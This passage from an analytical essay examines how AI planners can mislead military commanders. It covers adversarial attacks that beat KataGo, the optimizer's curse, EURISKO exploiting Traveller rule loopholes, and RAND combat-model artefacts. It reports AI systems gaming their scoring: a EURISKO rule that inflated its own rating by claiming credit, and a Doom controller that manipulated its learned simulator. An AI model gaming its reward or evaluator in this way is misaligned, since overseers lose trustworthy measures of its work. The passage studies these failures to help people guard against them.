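| Defence | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
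|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training, but they do show that attackers could still beat every defence with rings. The vision transformer program made the same mistake with a different kind of network, which counts against part of Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is learning only from self-play. They also mention a program that combines both types of network, which handled a set of ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

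The defences did make attacks harder. Another new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Programs also quickly learned to resist any particular attack, so Tseng and colleagues have some hope that training against a much larger variety would work. A contractor who repairs a planner's reported weakness and repeats the old test could likewise see a perfect result. The army would need to commission a new attack on the repaired planner to find out whether the weakness remained in another form.

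### Rare positions and an enemy who seeks them

If rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, a Go player looking for good advice can reasonably ignore the problem. Ordinary statistical checks would barely detect it. Suppose KataGo gives 10,000 positions a score of 99%, and ten of them contain a doomed ring. If it loses those ten and wins 99% of the others, its overall win rate is 98.9%, and the score looks almost perfectly calibrated.

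That frequency applies only to opponents who aren't trying to build rings. The adversary tries to build one in every game. Even in the ten losses that the team's expert examined, it had completed a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In war, an enemy has good reason to look for situations that a defender misjudges, so a planner's success rate in past exercises may poorly predict its success against a real enemy.

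An enemy commander may lack the means to find a planner's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues could consult KataGo's network on any position and play as many games as their computing power allowed against an unchanging program. Enemy commanders cannot repeat a campaign thousands of times, and they may not have a copy of the planner. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before they trained a program to attack it. Some later attacks were also hard for a person to learn, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts before one of them worked.

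But secrecy is only a partial defence. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, yet it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, programs that the best human players almost never beat. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same strategy. An enemy could therefore practise on his own planner, if it was trained in a similar way to the target, and would then need only one success against the target itself. Changing the software regularly would make this harder. After the adversary trained further against the newer KataGo, its win rate against the old version fell from 97% to 56%, though even 56% would be alarming for an army.

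## Plans chosen because the simulator is wrong

KataGo lost to an opponent that had learned to steer games into positions KataGo misjudged. A planner can run into its simulator's errors without such an opponent, because it searches for plans with high scores, and a plan can score high either because it is good or because the simulator overrates it. The more plans the planner compares, the more the top plan's score is likely to come from simulator error. This tendency is called selection of errors. It can mislead a commander even if the display accurately shows the plan the planner prefers and the score it gave that plan.

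### A thousand equal plans

Suppose the battalion's planner compares 1,000 plans that each leave a unit on the enemy's side of the river, varying the unit, place and timing. Each plan actually has a 45% chance of holding the river line, the same as withdrawing everyone. The simulator's scores are right on average, but each has a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the scores are within 8 points of the truth.

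The chance that the simulator overrates any particular plan by 26 points is only about 1 in 1,700. Among 1,000 plans, however, the chance that it overrates at least one of them that much is about 44%. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan scores about

45 + 3.24 × 8 ≈ 71

The commander's screen shows this percentage. The planner has also correctly scored the withdrawal at 45%. The 26-point gap between the two scores is entirely error, so the commander would lose 380 more soldiers without gaining anything.

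| Plans compared | Average of the highest error, in standard deviations | Score of the best-looking plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 52% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 76% |

A staff that compared three plans by hand, with equally large errors, would overrate its favourite by about 7 points. The planner's great advantage is that it can examine many more plans, but this also makes the winning score less credible, and the display doesn't show how many plans were examined.

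Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. The row for three plans matches their illustration, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* reprints. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because a clearly better option usually gets the highest estimate without help from error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their figures for this shrinkage because of an error in the simulation that produced them, but the pattern remained.

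### When some plans really are better

A thousand equal plans is an extreme case. If true values vary, a high score is partly evidence of a good plan. Let T be the standard deviation of the true values among the plans and E the standard deviation of the simulator's errors. If both follow bell curves and the average plan has a 45% chance, then

expected true chance = 45 + (score − 45) × T² / (T² + E²)

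If true values vary as much as the errors do, the fraction is one half. A plan that scores 71% then has an expected true chance of 58%, which cuts its apparent advantage from the displayed 26 points to 13. The plan therefore gives up about 29 soldiers for each percentage point gained, rather than about 15.

Choosing the plan with the highest score is still sensible here, but the commander would be mistaken to believe that score. With T and E both at 8 points, the scores have a standard deviation of 11.3 points, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans would score about 82%. Its expected true chance would be 63%, which is 18 points better than the average plan.

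A simulator may be less accurate for unusual plans than for routine ones, as He and colleagues found with MuZero, and this can change the order of the plans. Suppose an unusual sacrifice scores 71% with an E of 16 points, and a routine withdrawal scores 57% with an E of 4 points, while T is 8 points for both. The formula reduces the sacrifice to about 50% and the withdrawal to about 55%, so the commander should withdraw.

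Assuming independent errors probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the 1,000 plans will be near-copies, and a rule that overrates one will overrate the others too. If three-quarters of the error variance is common to all the plans, the part that differs between them has a standard deviation of 4 points, and selection adds 13 points instead of 26. The common error still distorts the comparison between these plans and withdrawal unless it affects withdrawal equally.

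Uneven search also distorts the comparison. Suppose the planner tries 1,000 sacrifices and ten withdrawals, all equally good, and their scores have independent errors of 8 points. The best sacrifice will score about 71% and the best withdrawal 57%. The 14-point gap arises only because the planner tried more sacrifices, which gave them more chances to be overrated. A staff that asks for equal effort on the foil therefore guards against this error as well as against a badly planned alternative.

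### More runs of the same simulator

A contractor might answer doubts about the 71% by running the plan 10,000 times. The standard error would then be √(0.71 × 0.29/10,000), or about half a percentage point. The contractor could correctly state on the display that the simulated chance is almost certainly between 70% and 72%.

The half point is sampling error, the variation from weather, breakdowns and other chance events inside the simulator. The 8 points are bias, a difference between the simulated result and the real one that more runs don't reduce. If a rule makes soldiers dig twice as fast as real soldiers can, they do so in all 10,000 runs. Together, the two errors have a standard deviation of √(8² + 0.5²), which is still about 8 points.

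Repeating the runs does correct a different selection error, which is choosing a plan because its first runs were lucky. Suppose the simulator is perfect but the planner runs each of the 1,000 equal plans only 100 times. Luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best-looking plan scores about 61%. If the planner runs that plan again with new random numbers, its score will on average return to 45%. The staff should ask for this check, which takes little computing time, but it can't detect an error in the simulator's rules because the new runs use the same rules.

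### EURISKO's fleets

The errors in these examples are random numbers, but those in an actual simulator come from particular rules that fit the world badly, and a long search can find those rules. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, found such rules in 1981 when it designed a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a war game with naval-style battles in space. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships and chose about 50 features for each, such as armour, engines and weapons.

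Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), reports that the game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that the best fleet had about 20 huge ships. EURISKO started with a similar fleet, made changes, simulated battles between the versions and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. It simulated some 10,000 battles, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

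In a typical tournament battle, EURISKO's fleet lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about five. At that point, its design might have looked like a blunder. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. EURISKO won the tournament, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit because he reviewed the program's results every morning and removed design rules that he considered invalid.

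Trading many cheap ships for a few expensive ones could make sense in a real war, but other parts of the design depended on oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Most of the ships also carried a single laser to absorb damage, a small sacrifice that worked only because the game's rules distributed damage unrealistically.

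Lenat concluded that EURISKO had found "unrealistic loopholes" in the rules and perhaps little that would apply to real ships. Most human players, he thought, had designed fleets by analogy with real life, which kept them close to what the game's authors expected. The program had no common sense to hold it back. He also pointed out that any 100-page model of the real world is bound to be incomplete. (Professional combat models have gaps too, including one in which a side can do worse with more troops.)

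EURISKO also found a loophole in its own scoring. It gave each of its concepts and design rules a numerical rating of worth. Johnson describes a new rule whose rating kept rising although it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the concepts with the highest ratings and entered itself as their creator. The battalion's planner could similarly exploit double-counted artillery.

### The ship that sank itself

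The story most relevant to planned losses is that EURISKO's fleet destroyed its own damaged ships to keep its speed. The story goes back to Lenat. In one sentence about the changed rules for 1982, *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes "a ship which, when damaged, fired on (and sunk) itself" so that the fleet as a whole would not lose agility.

That sentence is first-hand evidence, but it is the only evidence in Lenat's two 1983 papers. It concerns one ship and leaves open whether that ship ever sank itself in a tournament battle. Neither Lenat's account of the two tournaments in *EURISKO* nor Johnson's article, which draws on interviews with him, mentions the episode. The 1981 fleet is in print, but petedavies, a player who collected the surviving sources about 35 years later, could not find a list of the 1982 ships. In the same forum thread, *Eurisko and TCS*, players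 say that the published rules had no provision for scuttling a ship. They guess that a referee allowed it or that the tournament had a special rule about the agility of a whole fleet. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Lenat and EURISKO found the idea, but not that a fleet won by sinking its own ships.

Lenat lists the idea of sinking a damaged ship among the loopholes that the new rules had opened. For a player, the sacrifice was still sound if the referees accepted it, because the fleet only had to win under the tournament's rules. An admiral would have to ask why a damaged ship makes the others less agile. At sea it slows them only if they wait for it, and a commander can take off the crew or leave the ship behind with an escort. If the rules reduced the whole fleet's agility and offered no way to detach a ship, sinking it was a substitute for leaving it behind.

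Navies have sunk their own crippled ships, so an officer could find this recommendation plausible, whereas anyone would find the trick with 101 crew members absurd. The staff could test it by adding the missing option to the simulator. If leaving the ship behind then scores as well as sinking it, the original gain came from the gap in the rules. The simulator in the battalion example might have a similar gap. It might move the whole brigade at the pace of its slowest battalion, and the battalion in the town might have the worst trucks. Leaving that battalion there would then speed up everyone else's crossing. The staff could remove that benefit by letting the battalions cross separately in the simulator.

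Correcting the rules one at a time may not be enough. Lenat wrote that the rule changes for 1982 created more loopholes than they removed. He also warned that a program experimenting inside a simulator is "trapped in whatever world the simulation defined". Given a simulator of Newtonian physics, it would never discover relativity, no matter how many experiments it ran.

### A game in which the monsters stopped firing

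In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured how far a plan can depend on a simulator's errors by testing the same behaviour in a learned simulation of a game and in the real game. They used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

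The researchers first recorded 10,000 games with random moves. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die, which made it a simulator of the game. They then trained, entirely inside this simulator, a small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers by trying many variants and favouring those that survived longest. Finally, they let the controller play the real game.

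In early experiments, the controller learned movements that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing during some runs. If a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. This is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such behaviour usually takes the controller into situations unlike those in the training data, where the simulator is wrong. The controller also received the simulator's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the simulator. By analogy, the battalion's planner should base its moves only on information a commander would have, not on, for example, the simulated enemy's stored orders.

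A setting called temperature controlled how random the simulator was. At low temperatures it nearly always produced the most likely next picture, and at high temperatures it often produced less likely ones.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
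| Random moves | not applicable | 210 |
| Best earlier program | not applicable | 820 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the controller survived almost to the limit in the learned game but did no better than random moves in the real one. The simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, because firing was never the most likely next step, so it survived without having to find a trick. A displayed line from that simulator would have shown a player in perfect safety. Similarly, a simulator of the battalion's campaign that always chose the most likely enemy action could omit a night crossing, and every plan would then look safe from one.

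At 1.15, the controller instead did better in the real game than in the learned one. The learned game was harder and less predictable than the real one, so tricks that relied on a precise error in it seldom worked. At 1.30, the learned game was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results in the real game varied less from run to run.

Scores in the learned game fell steadily as the temperature rose, so a researcher who relied on them would have chosen 0.10, the setting that did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could compare the settings because they had the real game. An army has no real campaign in which to adjust its simulator's randomness, though it could use exercises.

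A person watching the simulated game at the 0.10 setting might have noticed that the monsters never fired. Noticing this, like noticing the impossible predictions in Tug of War, requires someone who knows the game and a simulator whose situations people can read. The tricks at other settings would be harder to spot, because they worked only in some runs and the simulator could not keep track of the number of monsters.

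### Correcting the score, adding models

The easiest remedy is to correct the score without changing the simulator. The formula with T and E is a simple case of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the plans as one population and pulls extreme estimates towards the population's average. A statistician's post, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), reports that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a paper the statistician co-wrote a year after theirs.

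Analysts need two numbers to estimate how much of a plan's simulated advantage is real. They can estimate E, the typical size of the simulator's errors, by validating it against exercises. They can calculate the spread of the scores from the planner's log. If the errors are independent of the plans' true values, the variance of the scores is T² + E², where T is the standard deviation of the true values. If E is 8 points and the 1,000 scores also have a standard deviation of 8, T is zero, and the analysts should suspect that the whole ranking is noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of 11.3, about half of an advantage is likely to be real. E is hard to estimate for an unusual sacrifice because an army has few similar past cases.

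Another remedy is to score each plan with several simulators and take the average. Four simulators with independent errors of 8 points produce an average with an error of 4 points, and the best of 1,000 equal plans then scores 58% instead of 71%. But simulators built from the same data or by people with the same training make similar mistakes, much as several Go programs misjudged the rings. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the average of *k* simulators has an error of

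8 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

points. With a correlation of 0.5, four simulators reduce the error only to 6.3 points, and the best-looking plan still scores about 65%. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 63%.

The planner can also subtract a penalty for disagreement between simulators. In an invented example, four simulators give the plan to leave the battalion 90%, 84%, 60% and 50%, an average of 71%. They give the plan to leave one company 66%, 64%, 62% and 60%, an average of 63%. The standard deviations are about 19 and 3 points. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the battalion plan drops to 52% and the company plan to 60%, so the planner recommends leaving one company instead.

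Penalizing plans for which simulators' predictions differ fails when all the simulators make the same mistake. Ha and Schmidhuber judge that earlier methods for estimating a simulator's uncertainty help somewhat but do not fully solve the problem. The penalty can also steer a planner away from unusual sacrifices, including sound ones, because predictions tend to differ most in situations that are rare in the simulators' data. MuZero's learned preferences for familiar actions involve a similar tradeoff.

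### Retesting the winner

A second simulator is a better check on the winning plan if it wasn't used to choose that plan. Suppose the plan to leave the battalion is one of the 1,000 equal plans and scored 71% through error alone. A second simulator with independent errors would score it at 45% on average, because the plan wasn't chosen for its score there. This is the reason for retesting a planner's recommendations in a trusted military simulation.

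The retest result depends on how different the two simulators are. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the retest produces 58% on average. A commander would still see a 13-point advantage for the sacrifice in the second simulator, although the true gain is zero. Two contractors could easily produce such a confirmation if they took their rule for urban defence from the same manual.

Selection bias can also return in the retest. If the staff runs the ten best plans through an independent second simulator and picks the one that scores highest there, the winner will score about 57% on average, even though all ten are truly at 45%. The staff could avoid this by running the winner through a third simulator, or by choosing a plan before the retest and using the new score only as an estimate. If the staff revises the plan after each disappointing retest, it is also selecting for high scores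 on the second simulator, and those scores gradually become less useful as a check.

The most direct remedy is to collect new data from the situations the planner's choices lead to. Ha and Schmidhuber propose training the controller in the learned game, letting it play the real one, using the new recordings to improve the simulator, and repeating the process. Their tasks were simple enough to need only one round. Aguilar Martín found that such recordings can expose faults that random games miss.

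For the battalion, the equivalent would be an exercise in which a battalion tries to hold a town while its brigade digs in behind a river. This would test the assumptions the recommendation depends on most, such as how long the battalion can hold the town. A brigade with an enemy division behind it has no time for an exercise, so the army would have to query the planner in peacetime to find which unusual plans it tends to recommend, and test those first.

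## RAND's combat model in which more troops do worse

A simulator can reward a loss even if no one has searched thousands of plans for ones that exploit its errors. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991), from the American research institute RAND, showed this with a very simple combat model. In some simulated battles, a side did worse because it had more troops, an effect combat modellers call non-monotonicity. This matters for planned losses because if adding troops can turn a simulated victory into a defeat, losing them can restore the victory.

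### The rules of the model

The model sets a small, effective army, Blue, against a larger and less effective one, Red. If *B*ₙ and *R*ₙ are their strengths after *n* time steps, then

*B*ₙ₊₁ = *B*ₙ − *R*ₙ/2048

*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ − *B*ₙ/512

Each Blue soldier therefore does four times as much damage as a Red one. In equations of this kind, which go back to the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, an army's power grows with the square of its numbers, so Blue's fourfold advantage makes up for being outnumbered two to one. In a fight to the finish, Red wins if it has more than twice as many soldiers as Blue.

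But real battles seldom go on until one army is destroyed. As Atkinson, Kress and MacKay point out, commanders keep units in reserve, and an army usually gives up once its losses reach a level it will not tolerate. The RAND model includes both. Vinyard's *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models* (2001) lists its rules.

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for 300 reinforcements | If Red has at least 4 times Blue's strength, or Blue falls below 80% of its starting strength | If Red has at most 2.5 times Blue's strength, or Red falls below 80% of its starting strength |
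| Withdraws and loses | If Red has at least 10 times Blue's strength, or Blue falls below 70% of its starting strength | If Red has at most 1.5 times Blue's strength, or Red falls below 70% of its starting strength |
| Delay before reinforcements arrive | 70 steps | 70 steps |
| Calls available | 5 | 5 |

In each step, both sides first decide whether to call for help, then whether to withdraw, and then they fight.

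### Ten soldiers too many

Suppose Blue starts with 350 soldiers. Red starts with 870 in one battle and 880 in the other. A pocket calculator is enough to follow both, because the two equations combine into

*R*ₙ + 2*B*ₙ = (*R*₀ + 2*B*₀) × (1023/1024)ⁿ

*R*ₙ − 2*B*ₙ = (*R*₀ − 2*B*₀) × (1025/1024)ⁿ

as long as no reinforcements arrive. In the first battle, for example, the starting values are 870 + 700 = 1,570 and 870 − 700 = 170. After 70 steps they have become 1,466 and 182. Half their sum is Red's strength, 824, and a quarter of their difference is Blue's, 321. When reinforcements arrive, the calculation starts again from the new strengths.

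| Step | Red starts with 870 | Red starts with 880 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red has 2.49 times Blue's strength and calls for help | Red has 2.51 times Blue's strength and does not call |
| 70 | Red's 300 arrive: Red 1,124, Blue 321 | Red 834, Blue 321 |
| 147 | Blue falls below 280 and calls for help | Fighting continues |
| 174 | Fighting continues | Blue falls below 280 and calls for help |
| 214 | Blue falls below 245 and withdraws, so Red wins | Fighting continues |
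| 244 | | Blue's 300 arrive: Red 737, Blue 554. Red has 1.33 times Blue's strength and withdraws, so Blue wins |

(The calculation assumes that a side waits for one group of reinforcements before calling the next. If it can call again at every step, the same sides win.)

The ten extra soldiers put Red just above the ratio at which it calls for reinforcements. Because Red is slowly wearing Blue down, the ratio rises from there, and Red never falls to the other trigger, 80% of its starting strength. Blue's reinforcements then lower the ratio so far that Red gives up at once, with 1,500 soldiers in reserve that it never called. The smaller Red army wins because it is weak enough at the start to trigger reinforcements. Its victory is narrow, since Blue withdraws three steps before its own reinforcements would have arrived.

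### How often the winner changes

Vinyard, a major in the US Marine Corps, ran 69,451 simulated battles with the model for his thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, varying Red's starting strength up to 3,500 and Blue's up to 2,000 in steps of ten. With Blue at 900, Red loses until it has about 2,800 soldiers and wins from there on, as expected. But with Blue at 450, the winner changes many times as Red grows from 700 to 1,800. The irregular region covers battles with up to about 500 Blue and 1,800 Red soldiers, so a user who tried only larger armies would have no reason to suspect it.

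That map varies two of the model's 18 settings. Vinyard also varied the others in pairs, one setting for each side, such as the two reinforcement delays. He drew 16 maps for each of the nine pairs, with different values for the remaining settings, and found non-monotonicity in 78 of the 144. It appeared in every map that varied the reinforcement delays, but in none that varied the withdrawal thresholds.

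Dewar and colleagues trace the widespread irregularities to mathematical chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two nearly identical battles unfold very differently. The growth comes from the second of the combined equations, which makes any difference in *R* − 2*B* slightly larger with each step. Reinforcements keep pushing the ratio between the armies back into the same range, so the fighting does not settle down and the difference keeps growing.

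Vinyard measured this growth by removing the withdrawal rule, so that the fighting could continue indefinitely, and calculating the same battle with different numbers of digits. In this version the losses per step were about ten times as high. A calculation with the usual 17 digits went wrong after 3,278 steps, when it put the ratio at 2.84 instead of 3.84. Each additional digit delayed the error by about 224 steps. The equations imply a similar number, since a difference that grows by 1% per step takes 231 steps to become ten times as large.

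At the original loss rates, a difference takes about 2,360 steps to grow tenfold. The battles with 870 and 880 Red soldiers last fewer than 250 steps, too few for such growth to matter. A single threshold in an unlucky place is enough to reverse the result. A military simulator could therefore show no chaos when tested and still give a side a better result when it loses troops, for no good reason.

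### A loss that helps only on paper

A planner advising Red could show, in simulations anyone can reproduce, that Red wins at step 214 if it sends ten soldiers away before the battle and loses at step 244 if it keeps them. But sending them away gains Red nothing that it could not get by calling for help immediately. If it keeps all 880 soldiers and does so, it wins at step 212.

In general, extra troops cannot hurt a commander who can leave them idle without the enemy reacting to their presence. Economists call this condition free disposal. If extra troops do hurt in a simulator, the simulated commander is probably following a rule that prevents him from using them sensibly. A staff can use free disposal to test a planner's claim that a side is better off without a unit. The staff adds the option of keeping the unit and doing everything else the same. If the advantage disappears, losing the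 unit achieved nothing.

A threshold can be harder to notice in a large simulation. Suppose the battalion's brigade has 3,500 soldiers, and the simulator sends the brigade extra artillery once it has lost 10% of its soldiers. If the battalion stays in the town, the brigade loses 500 soldiers, or 14%, and gets the artillery. If the battalion withdraws, the brigade loses 120, or 3%, and doesn't get it. Part of the 71% chance of holding the river then comes from artillery that a real corps commander could send in either case. This puts the foil at a disadvantage that the battalion could not remove by withdrawing more effectively.

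This weakens a common defence of combat models. According to *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the journal version of the RAND report, few modellers claim to predict the results of battles, but many say they can use their models to determine which of two options is better. The article argues that such comparisons require a model in which adding to a side's combat power never worsens that side's result. A with-and-without comparison is this kind of relative prediction, so a commander cannot dismiss doubts about the 71% and the 45% by saying that only the gap between them matters.

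### Moving the threshold

Analysts can look for such artefacts by repeating the paired comparison with slightly different starting strengths and thresholds to see whether the advantage keeps its sign. Three small changes are enough to reveal the artefact in the case of Red's ten soldiers.

| Change | Red starts with 870 | Red starts with 880 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Red wins | Red loses |
| Red calls for help at a ratio of 2.4 instead of 2.5 | Red loses | Red loses |
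| Red calls for help at a ratio of 2.6 instead of 2.5 | Red wins | Red wins |
| Blue starts with 340 instead of 350 | Red loses | Red loses |

The advantage of having fewer soldiers disappears each time, but small changes should not eliminate the time that the battalion gains for digging. If the town held for two days instead of three, the brigade would finish fewer trenches, but still more than if the enemy had followed immediately.

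Averages can hide this. Suppose an analyst treats Red's threshold as uncertain and draws it at random between 2.375 and 2.625, which is 5% either side of 2.5. Red then wins 56% of the battles with 870 soldiers and 44% with 880. The smaller army's advantage has shrunk to 11 percentage points, but a million runs would not remove it. The analyst can find the cause by using the same random threshold for both armies and comparing the battles pair by pair. In about 89% of the pairs, the ten extra soldiers make no difference. In the remaining 11%, the threshold lies between the two starting ratios.

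The battalion's staff should therefore ask for the individual pairs of runs as well as the averages. In the pairs where leaving the battalion behind decides the campaign, an analyst can check which rules took effect in one run but not the other. If it is usually the rule about extra artillery, the staff knows to question that rule. The test should vary each input by as much as the staff is uncertain about it. An intelligence officer who knows the enemy's strength only to within 10% learns little from a test that varies it by 1%.

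Real operations have thresholds too, so a result that changes sign is not always an artefact. A few hours may decide whether a reserve brigade reaches a river before the enemy, and the staff can check when the brigade left and how fast it is moving. But a rule that armies call for help at a ratio of exactly 2.5 does not correspond to anything a scout could report.

### Putting chance into the model

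The RAND report set off a years-long dispute among military analysts. Vinyard quotes the report as giving only two sure remedies, which were to remove the simulated decisions or to verify that the model behaves properly in the region of interest. Others objected to the model's decision rules. Cooper pointed out that the simulated commanders ignore their reserves when they decide to withdraw, as Red does when it gives up with 1,500 soldiers uncommitted. By Vinyard's account, counting the reserves made the irregularities disappear. Huber and Tolk largely eliminated them with decision rules that depend on the army's mission.

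Another analyst, Louer, recommended making the thresholds random, as he had done in the 1970s with a large US Army model. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar produced a counterexample in which random thresholds made the problem worse. Cooper replied that other rules in their model had prevented the random thresholds from ever taking effect. In *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, Lucas (1997) concluded that the results can depend substantially on where modellers put the randomness and how much they add.

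Saeger and Hinch ran into the same problem outside toy models, in work for the 1997 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's regular examination of its strategy and forces. In their model, which Vinyard identifies as the large Army simulation Vector-in-Command, more capability sometimes led to a worse outcome. They checked the program and the data and found both correct. They then varied selected inputs at random and fitted a curve to the probability of each outcome, but the curve depended on which inputs they varied. They knew of no way to tell in advance which inputs to choose or how far to vary them, so they recommended varying all of them, which is a great deal of work in a simulation with thousands of inputs.

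Vinyard, whose thesis Lucas supervised, tested the idea on the RAND model. He divided its settings into nine kinds, such as delays and attrition rates, and ran 64 combinations in which each kind was either fixed or random. For each combination, he simulated 1,000 battles at every point on the map of starting strengths. Random attrition rates helped most, reducing his measure of non-monotonicity by a factor of 10,000 on average. Some other combinations increased it a hundredfold.

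The improvement may have depended on unrealistic randomness. Vinyard writes that the random attrition rates had a standard deviation of 10% of the square root of their mean. For Blue's losses the mean is 1/2048, so the standard deviation would be about 4.5 times the mean, and roughly 40% of draws would be negative, meaning that Blue would gain troops under fire. Either the description is inaccurate or Vinyard smoothed the map with far more randomness than any battlefield has. Enough noise will smooth any map, which is another reason to ask how much of it a contractor has added.

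### If real battles are chaotic too

Vinyard warns against simply tuning a model until its irregularities vanish. Small causes can have large effects, as in the proverb about a battle lost for want of a horseshoe nail, and a model in which they never do may be less realistic than one in which they sometimes do. Dewar and colleagues were more cautious and, Vinyard reports, left open whether the chaos in a model reflects chaos on the battlefield.

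Even if real battles between armies of this size are so sensitive that ten soldiers can change the winner, the planner cannot use that sensitivity to justify a particular loss. To know whether Red should have 870 soldiers or 880, he would need a simulation with every strength and every delay exactly right. No army knows the enemy that well, and its own strength changes as soldiers fall ill or lose their way. In such a chaotic battle, the planner can at most estimate how often each side wins across the situations that fit the reports. The commander has a reason to leave the battalion behind if doing so makes his side win more often across those situations and an analyst can explain why, but not if the gain appears only at one exact set of numbers.

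### A base of sand

A simulator can pass every sensitivity test and still be wrong about war. Users need validation to detect such errors, and combat models have a poor record of validation. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) wrote that the US Department of Defense was becoming critically dependent on combat models but paid too little attention to whether their substance was right. Both had built or used such models, Davis at RAND and Blumenthal as a consultant to a national laboratory.

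They complained that the department spent little on collecting evidence about combat. Organizations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, or because it matched the impressions of the most senior officer involved. Some detailed models predicted losses far higher than any in history. Officers who trained on large war games "learned" that an attack fails without a big numerical advantage, because the games understated the effects of surprise and rapid manoeuvre. When policymakers asked in 1989 how small NATO's forces could safely become, the estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the analysts who presented them did not at first mention the disagreement.

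A simulator that underrates surprise and manoeuvre can make a planned sacrifice look better than it is, because it will overrate a battalion that stays put in a town and underrate alternatives such as a counterattack. An officer who trained on similar simulators might find both errors natural.

The 1991 Gulf War gave modellers an unusual chance to compare their forecasts with an outcome. According to Davis and Blumenthal, most of the analytic community was poorly prepared in November 1990, when the United States was considering an offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait. Its models concentrated on defence by the United States and its allies. Shortly before the war, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, whose combat model appears in Davis and Blumenthal's overview, estimated that about 1,000 to 4,000 Americans would die, but about 150 died in battle.

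Epstein published a range to express his uncertainty, but the outcome was far below it. Many Iraqi units surrendered or hardly fought after weeks of bombing. Although one forecast cannot settle the value of a whole class of models, an error about the enemy's will to fight would not cancel out in the battalion's comparison. If the enemy regiments are reluctant to attack, the brigade may have time to dig without the battalion's help, and the sacrifice would then gain much less than 26 percentage points.

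Larger collections of battles do not fit the usual formulas much better. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, compared force ratios with losses in several hundred engagements. According to one well-known rule of thumb, an attacker with three times the defender's strength should lose the same fraction of his force as the defender. Only one of 628 engagements came near the point where a RAND version of the rule predicts equal fractional losses. The institute also found little support for Lanchester's square law. The relation between force ratios and losses did not seem to change significantly between the battles of 1600–1900 and those of the 20th century.

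Defenders of military simulation answer that critics often attack the wrong equations. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, write that the Pentagon's simulations do not use Lanchester's equations with fixed loss rates. Terrain, preparation and tactics change the rates as the battle proceeds, and skilled users, including US Central Command before the Gulf offensive, have applied even old-fashioned models creatively. *Fractal Effects in Lanchester Models of Combat* (2009), an Australian defence report, nevertheless calls the equations widely misused and notes that they remain the combat mechanism in many simulation systems. Both accounts can be true, because a simulation can apply Lanchester's equations for one short step and then change the rates for the next. The defenders also concede that modellers agree the Pentagon's simulations of whole campaigns are "severely flawed",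 partly because they represent command decisions poorly and leave out chance.

More recent models have inherited some of these weaknesses. The Dupuy Institute reports in a post that the US Army's Center for Army Analysis has a war game whose methods for modeling casualties and breakpoints have failed to reproduce real outcomes. A breakpoint is the level of loss at which a unit stops fighting, like the 70% rule in the RAND model. The battalion's planner must contain a similar rule to predict that the town falls on day 3 with 100 of the 600 soldiers left. If the real battalion breaks after losing 200 men, the enemy gets the road much earlier.

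### What the rules can require

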